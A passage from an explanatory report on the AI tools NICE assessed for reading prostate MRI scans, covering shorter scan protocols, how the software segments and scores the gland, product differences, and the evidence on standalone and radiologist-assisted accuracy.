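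Shorter scans would relieve a different part of the system. Ng, Asif and colleagues tested them in the PRIME trial at 22 centres in 12 countries. In *Biparametric vs Multiparametric MRI for Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), they analysed 490 men who had never had a biopsy. Every man had the full scan with contrast. The radiologist first recorded a decision without seeing the contrast images, then looked at them and reported again. Men had a biopsy if either reading was suspicious.

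The shorter scan found significant cancer in 143 men (29.2%) and the full scan in 145 (29.6%). The difference was 0.4 percentage points, and the pessimistic end of the statistical range, 1.2 points, was well inside the 5 points the researchers had decided in advance to accept. Leaving out the contrast cuts the scan from 30–40 minutes to 15–20. It also saves the cost of the injection and removes the need for a doctor nearby in case of an allergic reaction.

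PRIME took place in favourable conditions. About 99% of the scans were good enough for diagnosis, and Medthority lists the radiologists' experience and the fixed order of the two readings among the trial's limitations. A hospital with older scanners or less experienced radiologists might do worse without the contrast images than the trial hospitals did. In a news release quoted by Urology Times (2025), Matthew Hobbs, director of research at Prostate Cancer UK, said that another UK trial was already under way and that NICE should prepare to review its guideline once both had reported.

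PRIME offers little help with reading the scans, though. A scanner that handles twice as many men in a day produces twice as many scans to report, and although each has fewer images, the radiologist still has to examine the whole gland. The extra scanners that the government expects to help deliver a million more scans a year across the NHS will also add to radiologists' workload. Shorter scans could therefore make the shortage of readers more pressing and strengthen the case for any software that saves them time.

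So far, heads of radiology departments report few such savings from AI. In the College's census, 58% of departments were using AI to help interpret some type of image. Of those, 13% said it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and the rest had noticed no change. The College suggests that AI can slow radiologists down by giving them more to consider, which may be worthwhile if they find more disease. Faster reading would also have a limited effect because consultants spend only about 48% of their working time reporting scans. They spend much of the rest on meetings, teaching and advising other doctors.

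These answers are weak evidence about prostate software because they cover all of radiology and some departments had only just installed their tools. One respondent, a radiologist who used AI for prostate MRI, wrote, "It probably helps, though the time taken to get it implemented was long".

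## What do the seven tools do with a scan, and how do they differ?

All seven products outline the prostate on a finished scan, mark areas that look suspicious, rate the risk of each area and draft a summary for the radiologist. They differ in which scans they accept, which patients they suit, where the software runs and how much the NHS has tried them. The scope that NICE published in March 2026 compares them, but its descriptions come from manufacturers, experts and public sources, and NICE did not independently evaluate those descriptions.

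### One scan, step by step

After the 71-year-old man has his MRI scan, the scanner saves the images as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images. They go to the hospital's PACS (picture archiving and communications system), which stores and displays them. A copy then goes to the AI software, which runs on a computer inside the hospital or on servers reached over the internet, depending on the product. Some companies also offer their tools through stand-alone websites or AI marketplaces, which are platforms that connect a hospital to several companies' products.

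Software of this kind usually begins by lining up the sets of images, because the patient may have moved slightly between them. It then outlines the prostate, a step called segmentation, by labelling each voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) as inside or outside the gland.

Many programs also separate the inner part of the prostate from the outer part. This boundary is important for programs that follow PI-RADS, because PI-RADS scores for each part are based mainly on a different kind of image. The boundary is harder to draw than the outline of the whole gland. The Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public contest for outlining programs, scored entries from 0 (no overlap with an expert's outline) to 1 (a perfect match). The best entry scored 0.90 for the inner part and 0.77 for the outer part, where most prostate cancers start.

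Next, the software rates how suspicious each voxel looks. It can display the ratings as a heat map, a coloured layer on top of the scan. It groups neighbouring voxels with high ratings into a region and gives that region a risk score, which often depends on its most suspicious voxel. Experts told NICE that heat maps and risk scores can help people understand the software's results, especially if they appear in the PACS, where the radiologist is already working. But a heat map doesn't show why the software found an area suspicious. Inflammation can look much like a tumour on MRI, so both may show up in the same colour.

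The software then drafts a report. DeepHealth's *Prostate MR Solution* describes software that fills in a PI-RADS template with the main findings and a map of the affected parts of the gland. The radiologist can correct the draft, for example by removing a mark from an area that looks inflamed rather than cancerous.

### How the software learns what cancer looks like

Most modern software of this kind rates suspicion with a neural network, a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The weights start out more or less random, so the first ratings are too. Developers then train the network on scans from men whose diagnosis they already know. If a man had a biopsy, his scan's label usually combines the pathologist's grade with an outline of the suspicious area that the needle sampled.

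Suppose a biopsy found a Grade Group 3 cancer in an area that the network rated at 0.2, on a scale where 1 means that significant cancer is certain. The training program calculates the error, commonly as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. Here the error is 1.61. The program adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process across thousands of scans. If the network later rates the same area at 0.7, the error falls to 0.36. In an area where the biopsy found no significant cancer, a rating of 0.2 would have given an error of only 0.22.

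Developers don't have to describe a tumour to the network, because it learns whatever patterns reduce the error, including some that have nothing to do with cancer. For example, if most of the cancers in the training scans came from one hospital, the network might learn to recognise that hospital's scanner. Developers therefore test it on scans they kept out of training, preferably from other hospitals.

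The labels can also be wrong. If the needle missed a tumour, the training program treats cancer as healthy tissue and adjusts the weights accordingly. If a clear scan did not lead to a biopsy, developers need years of follow-up before they can trust the label. Outlining tumours by hand is also slow. PI-CAI, an international competition for prostate MRI software, released 1,500 scans for training. Experts had outlined the suspicious areas in only about 80% of the cases, while an existing AI program supplied outlines for every case.

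A network may also perform differently in people who were rare in its training data. NICE's scope lists several groups who could be affected, including people from Black African or Caribbean backgrounds, people aged 40 or below, and those with a family history of prostate cancer, a very enlarged prostate or metal in the pelvis. The companies may have trained their products on quite different populations. The York group's protocol, which NICE also published, states that the group's economic model may not be able to quantify the effect of those differences.

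All seven products use fixed algorithms, meaning their weights do not change as a hospital uses the software. If a radiologist deletes a false alarm, the product does not learn from the correction and will probably make the same mistake on a similar scan. Fixed weights make the software easier to test, because its behaviour stays the same. Companies can still release new versions with different weights, and NICE cautions that studies of an old version may not show how well a new one works. Even an unchanged product can become less accurate if the hospital changes how it takes the images.

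### Why it helps to measure the prostate automatically

Segmentation also gives the prostate's volume, which doctors need to calculate PSA density (PSA level divided by volume) for men with a score of 3.

A radiologist can estimate the volume by measuring the gland's length, width and height, multiplying them together and then multiplying by 0.52. The formula treats the prostate as an ellipsoid, a shape like a slightly squashed ball. Suppose the man's PSA is 7 nanograms per millilitre and the radiologist measures his prostate as 5.4 by 4.2 by 4.2 centimetres:

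- Volume: 0.52 × 5.4 × 4.2 × 4.2 = 49.5 ml
- PSA density: 7 ÷ 49.5 = 0.14

A second radiologist measures the same scan and gets 2 millimetres less in each direction:

- Volume: 0.52 × 5.2 × 4.0 × 4.0 = 43.3 ml
- PSA density: 7 ÷ 43.3 = 0.16

Doctors often use 0.15 as the threshold, and a biopsy is more advisable above it. A difference about the width of a grain of rice could therefore change the advice the man gets from the same scan and blood test.

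Software calculates the volume by counting the voxels inside its outline of the prostate, instead of using the formula. If each voxel has a volume of 0.75 cubic millimetres, a 49.5 ml prostate contains 66,000 of them. A fixed algorithm should give the same volume each time it analyses the same scan, and nobody has to measure the prostate by hand. The PSA level still has to come from the blood test.

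A repeatable measurement can still be wrong. If the outline included 10 ml of the neighbouring bladder, the man's PSA density would appear to be a falsely reassuring 0.12. The radiologist therefore needs to check the outline, and DeepHealth says that users of its product can redraw it. The company also says that its software reduced the variation between radiologists' outlines by 65% in its own unpublished study, in which 12 radiologists read 250 scans.

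### Four uses for the same analysis

NICE lists four reasons a hospital might want the software: more accurate detection, faster reading of urgent scans, more consistent reports and less work for radiologists. All four rely on the same analysis but require different things from it.

The software can improve detection only by drawing the radiologist's attention to cancers they might have missed or by giving them reason to doubt a false alarm. Its effect may depend on when the radiologist sees the results. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Prostate Intelligence™ (PI™)* (2024), an entry in the College's register of AI products, describes Pi as a diagnostic aid that provides "a secondary read". This suggests that the radiologist forms an opinion first and then checks it against the software's results. A radiologist who sees the software's marks from the start may finish sooner, but is also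 more likely to be swayed by them.

To move urgent scans up the queue, software must analyse each scan as soon as it arrives, before anyone opens it, and pass the result to the list from which radiologists choose their next scan. A tool that runs only when a radiologist clicks on it cannot do this.

The hospital may also need a different cut-off for the queue. In the first section's invented results, 57 of the 100 men scored 3 or more, and 41 scored 4 or 5. A cut-off of 3 would catch more cancers, but it would put more than half of the scans at the front of the queue, so the wait for the most urgent ones would shorten by less.

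It is uncertain whether all the products are meant for sorting a queue. NICE's scope summarises the intended use of every product except hProstate, and these summaries cover detecting, assessing or reporting on abnormalities but do not mention sorting a queue. The companies' full instructions may include it, and a hospital would need to check, because a product's regulatory approval covers only the purposes for which the company sells it.

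More consistent reports could help the person who takes the biopsy, because they could work from a standard map instead of interpreting a written description of where the suspicious area lies. DeepHealth's software can also send the outlines to fusion biopsy systems, which overlay the suspicious area from the MRI scan on live ultrasound images to guide the needle. Hall (2026) reports that the software works with 11 such systems. Sending the outlines this way would reduce errors in passing on the location, but the needle would still go to the wrong place if the radiologist and the software had both marked the wrong area.

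The software could save time by doing routine tasks such as outlining the gland, calculating PSA density and preparing the images for a biopsy. The radiologist still has to check the results and deal with any false alarms, so the time needed for the whole report does not fall by the same amount.

### DeepHealth's product and its names

The October draft's DeepHealth Prostate began as Quantib Prostate, made by Quantib, a Dutch company that is now part of DeepHealth. NICE's March documents also call it Prostate Suite and Prostate Health. DeepHealth now sells it as Prostate MR Solution, although the company's web page also uses the names Prostate Suite and DeepHealth Prostate. The current package contains several programs, including an image viewer.

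ProstateAI is one component of this package. It detects suspicious areas and classifies their risk. When NICE published its scope in March 2026, the older Quantib Prostate had a CE mark, but ProstateAI was still going through regulatory approval.

The US Food and Drug Administration has since cleared "DeepHealth ProstateAI" for sale, in a letter of 29 April (FDA, 2026). The applicant was Quantib B.V. of Rotterdam, with DeepHealth handling the correspondence, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). A company can sell a device in Britain with a CE mark, but not with US clearance alone. DeepHealth announced on 19 May, five months before NICE's draft appeared, that ProstateAI had received a CE mark, according to Imaging Technology News' *DeepHealth Receives FDA Clearance, CE Mark for Neuro, Prostate and LumbarMR* (2026).

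The names also matter when hospitals assess the evidence. On its web page, DeepHealth cites both a 2022 study of Quantib Prostate and the study it ran to get ProstateAI cleared in the US. A hospital considering the product would need to ask which version it would receive and which studies tested that version.

### The products compared

The table combines NICE's scope with the later information about ProstateAI and the College's register. NICE's draft recommends only the first five products for use.

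| Product and company | Regulatory mark and class | Scans accepted | Where it runs | Unsuitable or less reliable for | NHS use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR (Siemens Healthineers) | CE, Class IIb | bpMRI and mpMRI, but does not use the contrast images | Cloud or local | Metal implants; image artefacts; incomplete or non-standard scans | In use, apparently since 2022 |
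| DeepHealth Prostate (DeepHealth) | CE, Class IIb for Quantib Prostate; CE for ProstateAI | bpMRI and mpMRI | Cloud | Poor images; other disease that confuses the picture; previous prostate surgery or radiotherapy | None by March 2026 |
| ProstatID (Bot Image) | UKCA, Class IIb | mpMRI; bpMRI if the images are good enough | Cloud or local | Metal hips; prostate removal; past or current prostate or cancer treatment; biopsy in the past 8–12 weeks; recent hormone-blocking drugs | None by March 2026 |
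| Prostate Intelligence (Lucida Medical) | CE, Class IIb | bpMRI and mpMRI | Cloud or local | Biopsy in the past 6 weeks; major prostate or urethral treatment; poor images; scans that do not follow the PI-RADS protocol or use a coil in the rectum | In use |
| QP-Prostate (Quibim) | UKCA, Class IIa; CE, Class IIb | bpMRI and mpMRI | Cloud | Children; metal implants that spoil the images; removal of much or all of the prostate; treatment that changes how it looks; scans with artefacts or a coil in the rectum | In use |
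| hProstate (hevi AI) | CE, Class IIa | bpMRI | No information | No information | None by March 2026 |
| mdprostate (mediaire) | CE, Class IIb | bpMRI and mpMRI (contrast optional) | Local | Prostate smaller than 5 ml; partial or full prostate removal; image artefacts, for example from hip implants | None by March 2026 |

The classes reflect the risk a device poses if it goes wrong, not its accuracy, and run from I through IIa and IIb to III, the highest. The same product, QP-Prostate, is in Class IIa under its British mark and Class IIb under its European one. This is probably because Britain's rules derive from an older European directive, while the current EU regulation puts more diagnostic software in the higher classes. hProstate's Class IIa mark therefore does not mean that its software is worse than the others.

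Hospitals that leave out the contrast injection could use any of the five recommended products, although ProstatID accepts these shorter scans only if the images are good enough. Hospitals that still use contrast would benefit less from AI-Rad Companion, which does not analyse the contrast images, so the radiologist would have to assess those without the software's help.

The companies say their tools generally work with the makes and strengths of scanner that the NHS commonly uses. Imaging Technology News' *MRI Study Shows AI Could Help Avoid Prostate Biopsies* (2026) gives some support for this, describing a study of DeepHealth's software that used scans from five manufacturers' machines. DeepHealth Prostate and QP-Prostate run only in the cloud, so a hospital that does not allow patients' scans to leave its own computers could not use them.

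Many of the restrictions on patients hardly matter for the use that NICE assessed. Its draft covers people who have never had a prostate biopsy, so a recent biopsy would not rule any of them out, and few would have had prostate cancer treatment. Metal hips are a bigger problem because many men who have prostate scans are old enough to have had a hip replaced. Metal distorts the magnetic field and can blur or warp nearby parts of the image.

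If the 71-year-old man had a metal hip, Bot Image's instructions would rule out using ProstatID. Quibim's would rule out QP-Prostate if the metal had affected the quality of the scan. Siemens says only that metal implants can reduce its product's performance, which leaves more to the radiologist's judgement. The hospital would need to be able to report some scans without its AI tool, whichever one it had bought.

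ProstatID's restriction on hormone-blocking drugs could also exclude some trans women. They usually still have a prostate after gender-affirming surgery, and some take anti-androgens, which block the effect of testosterone. Bot Image rules out anyone who has taken anti-androgens in the past six months, or drugs that act on the hormones controlling testosterone production in the past 12 months.

The label "in use" covers both clinical work and research. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI-Rad Companion* (2024) records that an unnamed hospital began using Siemens' software for clinical work in April 2022. The College's entry for Pi lists research installations at three NHS trusts: Derby and Burton, Nottingham, and Kettering. Both entries date from February 2024, and the hospitals' use may have changed since then.

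Pi has since had a larger trial, a pilot that NHS England agreed to fund at up to 15 hospitals, including a rapid diagnosis service in Leeds, according to Digital Health's *NHS AI trial to diagnose prostate cancer up to a month faster* (2025). Pharmaceutical Technology reported that the plan was to analyse 10,000 scans, starting in Leeds in early 2026. A pilot of that size could give Lucida Medical a head start in collecting the NHS data the committee wants.

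## How accurate are the tools on their own?

Researchers often test prostate software by running it on old scans without a radiologist and comparing its scores with the men's biopsy results. Ponsiglione (2026) pointed out that most research on CE-marked products covers either this standalone accuracy or whether the software is practical to use. NICE instead assessed the software as an aid to a radiologist reading the scan.

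Standalone accuracy still matters because software that overlooks a tumour may falsely reassure the radiologist, and every false alarm takes time to dismiss. It matters most when the software is used to sort the queue of scans, because the software scores them before any radiologist has seen them.

### Prostate Intelligence at six NHS hospitals

The most direct NHS evidence concerns Pi, Lucida Medical's product. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025), Giganti, Moreira da Silva and colleagues ran version 2.4 on the scans of 252 patients, 42 from each of six NHS hospitals. The scans were taken between August 2018 and October 2022 on six machines from two manufacturers. Of the patients, 78 (31%) had clinically significant cancer.

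The researchers compared Pi with the original radiologists' reports. These radiologists were specialists with experience of more than 1,000 prostate scans and support from a multidisciplinary team. Pi rates each patient on a continuous scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers set its cut-off at 3.5 before the test. A score of 3 or more from the radiologists counted as a flag.

| Measure | Pi | Original radiologists |
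|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 99% |
| Specificity | 67% | 73% |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Significant tumours found, out of 96 | 83 | 89 |

The radiologists did better on all four measures. Giganti and colleagues still concluded that Pi "matches the performance" of the radiologists because it passed a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. They set the margin at a loss of 0.10 in AUC. The measured loss was 0.04, and the upper end of its confidence interval was 0.078. Pi would have failed with a margin of 0.05, and the researchers recommend larger studies with smaller margins.

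The comparison was demanding, though. Radiologists in a hospital without prostate specialists might not reach 99% and 73%, and Pi could compare more favourably with them.

Pi's results varied between hospitals, with an AUC of 0.99 at two of them and 0.83 at another. At one hospital it detected every significant cancer but cleared only 23% of the other patients. Each hospital had only 42 patients, so chance probably explains part of the variation, but Giganti and colleagues suggest that two of the six hospitals might need their own cut-offs. Five of the hospitals had also supplied earlier scans for Pi's training. The researchers chose the sixth, which had supplied none, because it had the most ethnically diverse patients and a scanner model new to Pi. Pi's AUC there was 0.92, which is reassuring, although 42 patients are too few to show whether the software works equally well for every ethnic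 group.

The researchers selected the 252 patients from 465 cases. They excluded 63 patients because of poor images, including 29 with air in the rectum and 12 with a metal implant, but a hospital using Pi would still have to report on such patients. They also excluded 62 patients who had only a biparametric scan, so the results do not cover the shorter scans that some NHS centres use. Other exclusions, such as those of 42 patients on active surveillance, fit NICE's scope.

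Lucida Medical paid for the study. The authors include its employees, shareholders and paid consultants, and some of those consultants marked the tumours on the scans. Their marks served as the correct answers. Companies commonly fund early studies of their own devices, and these authors declared their interests. Still, a similar result from an independent team would be more convincing.

### How the cut-off changes the result

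Giganti and colleagues published Pi's sensitivity and specificity at four cut-offs. The table converts their percentages into approximate numbers of patients.

| Cut-off | Patients with significant cancer missed, out of 78 | False alarms, out of 174 |
|---|---|---|
| Pi, 2.5 or more | 1 | 120 |
| Pi, 3 or more | 4 | 89 |
| Pi, 3.5 or more | 4 | 57 |
| Pi, 4 or more | 12 | 35 |
| Original radiologists, 3 or more | 1 | 47 |

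Raising Pi's cut-off from 3 to 3.5 removes about 32 false alarms, apparently without missing any more patients with cancer. Raising it further to 4 removes another 22 but misses eight more patients with cancer, or roughly one for every three false alarms avoided.

The table also allows a fairer comparison with the radiologists, who missed one patient with cancer. Pi needs a cut-off of 2.5 to match that, and at that cut-off it raises 120 false alarms, compared with the radiologists' 47. This gap depends on very few patients, because Pi detects only three more cancers at 2.5 than at 3.5.

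The best cut-off depends on what happens after the tool flags a possible cancer. If every flag led to a biopsy, 120 false alarms would be unacceptable. But a radiologist who checks each flag can dismiss some of the false alarms, and may prefer a low cut-off that misses fewer cancers.

Researchers can make software look better by choosing the cut-off after they have seen the results. A study of Siemens' AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR shows that such an improvement may mean little. Bayerl, Appel and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of AI-powered prostate MRI against biopsy ground truth*, ran the software on 122 scans from a single German centre, all followed by a biopsy. The software gives each suspicious area a score from 60 to 100. It converts scores below 80 to PI-RADS 3, and scores of 80 or more to PI-RADS 4 or 5, depending on the size of the area.

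With a cut-off of PI-RADS 4, the software had a sensitivity of 94.7% and a specificity of 63.1%. Bayerl and colleagues then searched the finer scale for the cut-off that gave the best combination of the two, which was 81. Specificity rose to 70.8% while sensitivity stayed the same. The whole improvement came from five scans that scored exactly 80, all from men without significant cancer. In another group of patients, a man scoring 80 might well have cancer. The researchers acknowledged that the gain was fragile and not statistically significant.

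The result at PI-RADS 4 is more dependable because the researchers had specified that cut-off beforehand. Even so, the scans date from 2014 to 2017, and scanners and scanning methods have changed since then. All the scans came from Siemens scanners, and the researchers include Siemens employees. The study compared its results only with published averages from other studies, not directly with the radiologists who first read the scans.

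The software in the study was newer than the scans. Bayerl and colleagues tested version VA60 and believe theirs is the first clinical evaluation of it, since earlier published studies used older versions. The results of those studies may not apply to VA60.

### Men who never had a biopsy

In the study of Pi, 115 of the 252 patients had no biopsy because their radiologist had scored the scan 1 or 2. Giganti and colleagues counted all of them as free of significant cancer. This was probably right for most, since about 90% had a PSA density below 0.15, but a few may have had an undetected cancer.

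Such a cancer would distort the comparison in the radiologists' favour. If the radiologist missed it and Pi flagged it, the study would count the radiologist's all-clear as correct and Pi's result as a false alarm. If both missed it, the study would count both as correct. Even among patients who had a biopsy, doctors took targeted samples only from areas a radiologist had marked. The true sensitivity of both is therefore probably lower than the published figures, and the gap between them may be smaller than reported.

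The PARADIGM trial, which Syfrah lists, should avoid much of this problem because the AI and the radiologist read each scan independently, and the biopsy follows both readings.

### Studies of men who all had a biopsy

Other researchers avoid assumptions about clear scans by studying only men who had a biopsy. But this leaves out most of the men whom radiologists correctly cleared, so the radiologists' false alarm rate appears far higher than it is.

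In *Diagnostic performance of a fully automated AI algorithm for lesion detection* (2025), Engel, Nedelcu and colleagues tested Siemens' syngo.via MR Prostate on 272 such men at a hospital in Freiburg, Germany. This is a different product from AI-Rad Companion but uses the same rules to convert its scores to PI-RADS. *Multi-Center Benchmarking of a Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of a research version of Siemens' software on 91 men from three German university hospitals. Siemens employees co-wrote both papers.

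The largest of these studies tested mdprostate, one of the two products NICE's draft does not recommend for use. In *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*, Ferreira, Thomas and colleagues (2026) ran version 1.3.0 on the scans of 959 men at a Norwegian referral hospital. The table compares the software in each study with the radiologists' readings. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity.

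| Study | PI-RADS cut-off | Software | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engel and colleagues, 272 men | 3 | 94% / 46% | 99% / 7% |
| Engel and colleagues, 272 men | 4 | 90% / 58% | 96% / 31% |
| *Multi-Center Benchmarking*, 91 men | 3 | 97% / 54% | 98% / 29% |
| *Multi-Center Benchmarking*, 91 men | 4 | 91% / 57% | 92% / 64% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 959 men | 3 | 91% / 37% | 96% / 21% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 959 men | 4 | 88% / 43% | 86% / 52% |

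The radiologists' specificity in Freiburg was 7%, mainly because of how men entered the study. Radiologists had given only 11 of the 272 men a score of 1 or 2, so they had correctly cleared very few. This did not limit the software's specificity in the same way, so its 46% is not directly comparable.

In the Freiburg study, the software would have correctly cleared 62 of the men whom radiologists had flagged, and some of them might have avoided a biopsy. It would also have cleared eight flagged men who had significant cancer.

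With a cut-off of 3, the software in all three studies raised fewer false alarms than the radiologists and missed more cancers. With a cut-off of 4, the radiologists raised fewer false alarms in two of the three studies. The comparison changes because the software seldom gives a score of 3. In Norway, mdprostate gave that score to 34 men and the radiologists gave it to 125, so moving the cut-off from 3 to 4 changed the radiologists' results much more. A 3 from the software does not mean the same as a 3 from a radiologist, and a company could make its product look better or worse by choosing which cut-off to report.

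mdprostate missed more significant cancers than the radiologists did, which is a concern. With a cut-off of 3, it missed 72 men with significant cancer, compared with 33 for the radiologists. Sixteen of those 72 men had cancers in Grade Groups 4 and 5, the most aggressive, compared with six of the men the radiologists missed. The software raised fewer false alarms, 81 compared with 102. The AUCs were nevertheless similar, at 0.739 for the software and 0.763 for the radiologists.

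Significant cancer was much more common among the Norwegian men than in a typical group of NHS patients. It was found in 830 of the 959 (86.5%), against 31% in the study of Pi. As a result, 60% of the men whom mdprostate cleared had significant cancer, a figure that would be much lower in an ordinary clinic. If 310 of 1,000 men had significant cancer, as in the study of Pi, and the software kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would miss 27 of them and correctly clear 257 of the other 690. About one in ten of the men it cleared would have significant cancer.

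However, sensitivity and specificity may not stay the same. A referral hospital may see more large tumours, which are easier to detect. The Norwegian specificity figure is based on only 129 men without significant cancer.

An earlier study by Bayerl and colleagues, from 2024, also tested mdprostate (Health Imaging, *Commercially available AI significantly improves prostate MRI report consistency*). Among 123 men, with a cut-off of 4, the software had a sensitivity of 85.5%, close to the Norwegian result. Its specificity was 63.2%, about 20 percentage points higher than in Norway.

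Emily Knott of Stanford University and colleagues tested a later version of Siemens' syngo.via on 600 men and presented the results at a radiology conference that ended on 3 December 2026. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026) reported that the software had a lower specificity than radiologists reading without it, the reverse of the Freiburg result. Its AUC was 0.832 for the 358 men who had never had a biopsy, the group that NICE's draft covers. The AUC was only 0.707 for the 123 men on active surveillance, which supports NICE's decision not to assume that its assessment applies to them.

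### Company figures for ProstatID and DeepHealth Prostate

Bot Image has publicised a comparison of ProstatID with 13 radiologists reading the same scans. The software had an AUC of 0.936 and the radiologists had an AUC of 0.742, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. The article cites no published paper and does not give the number of patients, the company's method of selecting them or the cut-off for flagging a scan. Without these details, readers cannot tell how many cancers ProstatID would miss in practice or how many false alarms it would raise.

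The radiologists' low score is a reason for caution. Their AUC was 0.763 in the Norwegian study, 0.786 in Freiburg and 0.95 in the British study of Pi. Differences in skill probably don't explain so wide a range. The mix of patients and the method of confirming cancer also affect the AUC, and even good radiologists will score low in a study with many difficult scans. For the same reason, ProstatID's 0.936 does not show that it is more accurate than Pi, which scored 0.91 on different patients.

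In October 2026 DeepHealth announced a study of 787 men, 380 of whom had significant cancer. Imaging Technology News reported a sensitivity of 98.4% with 18.9% fewer biopsies. Those results come from combining the software's assessment with a radiologist's, so they do not show how accurate the software is alone.

None of these studies tested QP-Prostate or hProstate, and results for the other products cannot stand in for theirs.

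### Larger studies of other AI models

Some of the largest studies are about AI models that are not on NICE's list. They can show how accurate this kind of software can be, but not whether a particular product is that accurate.

The best-known study is the PI-CAI competition, whose main results Saha, Bosma and colleagues published in 2024. They combined the five best entries into one system and compared it with the radiologists' original reports, using scans from four centres in northern Europe. Giganti and colleagues describe the combined system as non-inferior to the radiologists, with a margin of 5% rather than the 10% used in Giganti's own study. Of the men with a clear scan, 59% had no biopsy, but the PI-CAI researchers followed up clear cases for two years, which helps to catch missed cancers.

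Hospitals could not buy the winning system, because it was a research combination of five programs. It was also uncertain whether the result would hold outside those four centres.

Saha's team, led from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, addressed that uncertainty with a successor called PI-CAI-2B. They had announced the study in a 2025 protocol and published the results in October 2026 under the name SCARLET-1. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist Assessment*, reported that they trained the model on 18,471 scans and tested it on patients from three earlier trials:

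| Trial | Patients | Why they had a scan | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 476 | Suspected cancer | 0.86 |
| STHLM3-MRI | 1,108 | Screening | 0.89 |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM | 390 | Screening | 0.84 |

PRIME, the trial that compared shorter scans with full ones, is the most relevant to NICE's draft because its patients had never had a biopsy. The model agreed with the diagnosis from standard care in 83% of these patients, compared with 67.4% for radiologists reading without AI.

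The researchers explained in their protocol that they could not fairly use accuracy as the main measure, because most men with a clear scan had neither a biopsy nor any follow-up. For those men, the model's result could match the doctors' conclusion and both could be wrong. Saha and colleagues therefore described the AI as comparable to standard-of-care readings, not better than them.

The same cut-off also produced different results in the two screening trials. The researchers set the model to raise few false alarms, with a specificity of 88–90% and a sensitivity of 73–76%. In STHLM3-MRI, it found about 26% more significant cancers than the radiologists but would have more than doubled unnecessary biopsies. In IP1-PROSTAGRAM, it found a similar number of cancers to the radiologists and would have reduced unnecessary biopsies by more than 19%. Saha and colleagues therefore advise hospitals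 to test such software on their own patients before relying on it, and to keep checking its results as the mix of patients changes.

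## Do radiologists read scans better or faster with AI?

Because the tools are only allowed to assist radiologists, NICE set out to compare radiologists who have the software with those who don't. The results depend partly on whether radiologists ignore the software's good advice or follow its bad advice, and on whether it catches tumours they tend to overlook, so more accurate software won't necessarily help them more. NICE's outside assessors also planned to look at reading time, and at whether a radiologist's experience affects speed or accuracy.

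### How a reader study works

Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, in which radiologists read the same scans with and without AI. The scans are old, so the researchers already know from biopsies and follow-up which men had significant cancer.

Suppose a radiologist reads 60 scans, 30 with the software's marks and 30 without. Four weeks later the radiologist reads all 60 again in a different order, this time with the marks on the other 30. The gap, known as a washout period, gives the radiologist time to forget the scans. Because the same person reads each scan both ways, a difference in the results is unlikely to come from better readers or easier scans in one group.

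Such a study can show whether software changes a radiologist's conclusions, but it is a poor guide to how radiologists perform in routine work. The readers know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers, and they often work on an unfamiliar screen. The study is also too short to show whether they would trust the software too much after months of good results, or start ignoring it after too many false alarms. It ends once the readers have scored the scans, so it cannot show what happens to patients.

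### The PI-CAI reader study

The organisers of the PI-CAI competition ran a large international study of this kind, *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 61 readers from 53 centres in 17 countries. The AI system combined five programs from the competition.

The scans came from 360 men at four European hospitals, of whom 122 (34%) had significant cancer. Each reader read 60 scans in two sessions, four weeks apart. In the assisted readings, the software displayed a map of suspicious areas and gave each man a score from 1 to 10. The readers knew each man's age, PSA level and prostate volume whether or not they were using AI.

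| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.882 | 0.916 |
| Sensitivity, score of 3 or more | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Specificity, score of 3 or more | 46.7% | 50.1% |

All three improvements were statistically significant but small. Across the 360 men, they amounted to about three more significant cancers found and ten fewer false alarms. The average number of insignificant cancers that readers flagged stayed at 35.

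The software alone had an AUC of 0.947, better than the readers achieved with its help. The readers improved only about half as much as they could have by copying its scores. But the test suited the software, because it had already performed well on patients from the same project, 84% of the scans came from one manufacturer's machines, and the researchers left out scans with severe artefacts. In a hospital whose scans differed from these, a radiologist who overruled the software might more often be right.

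Readers gave a different score with AI in 33% of cases. In 17% of cases, the score crossed the usual biopsy threshold between 2 and 3. Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, because radiologists don't always give a scan the same score twice. No reader scored the same scan twice without AI, so the study can't show how many of the changes were due to the software.

Twilt and colleagues note that smaller studies found larger benefits. In one of these, Sun and colleagues tested 16 readers on 480 scans, and specificity rose from 57.7% to 71.7% with AI. The PI-CAI result is probably a better guide to what a mixed group of radiologists would gain, because its readers came from so many hospitals.

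### Siemens' software

A smaller study of a commercial product, Siemens' syngo.via MR Prostate AI (not AI-Rad Companion), found no clear benefit (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026, *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*). Six readers scored the scans of 100 patients, 26 of whom had significant cancer. They scored each scan unaided, then immediately looked at the software's results and scored it again.

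The AUC was 0.86 without AI and 0.87 with it. Sensitivity fell from 89% to 87%, and specificity stayed at 73%. None of the differences was statistically significant.

With only 26 cancers, the study could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in the PI-CAI study. It also had no washout period, and a radiologist who has just settled on a score may be reluctant to change it. The six readers changed only 35 of their 600 scores. Ponsiglione and colleagues defend the design as closer to real practice, where a radiologist can look at the scan and then check the software's results before finishing the report. About a third of the patients had already had a biopsy, so NICE's draft would not cover them.

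Ponsiglione's paper summarises other studies of the same Siemens software, which had different results. Labus and colleagues found that it helped less experienced radiologists. With AI, these readers were right 57% of the time when they flagged a cancer, compared with 50% without it, and 81% of the time when they cleared a patient, compared with 70%.

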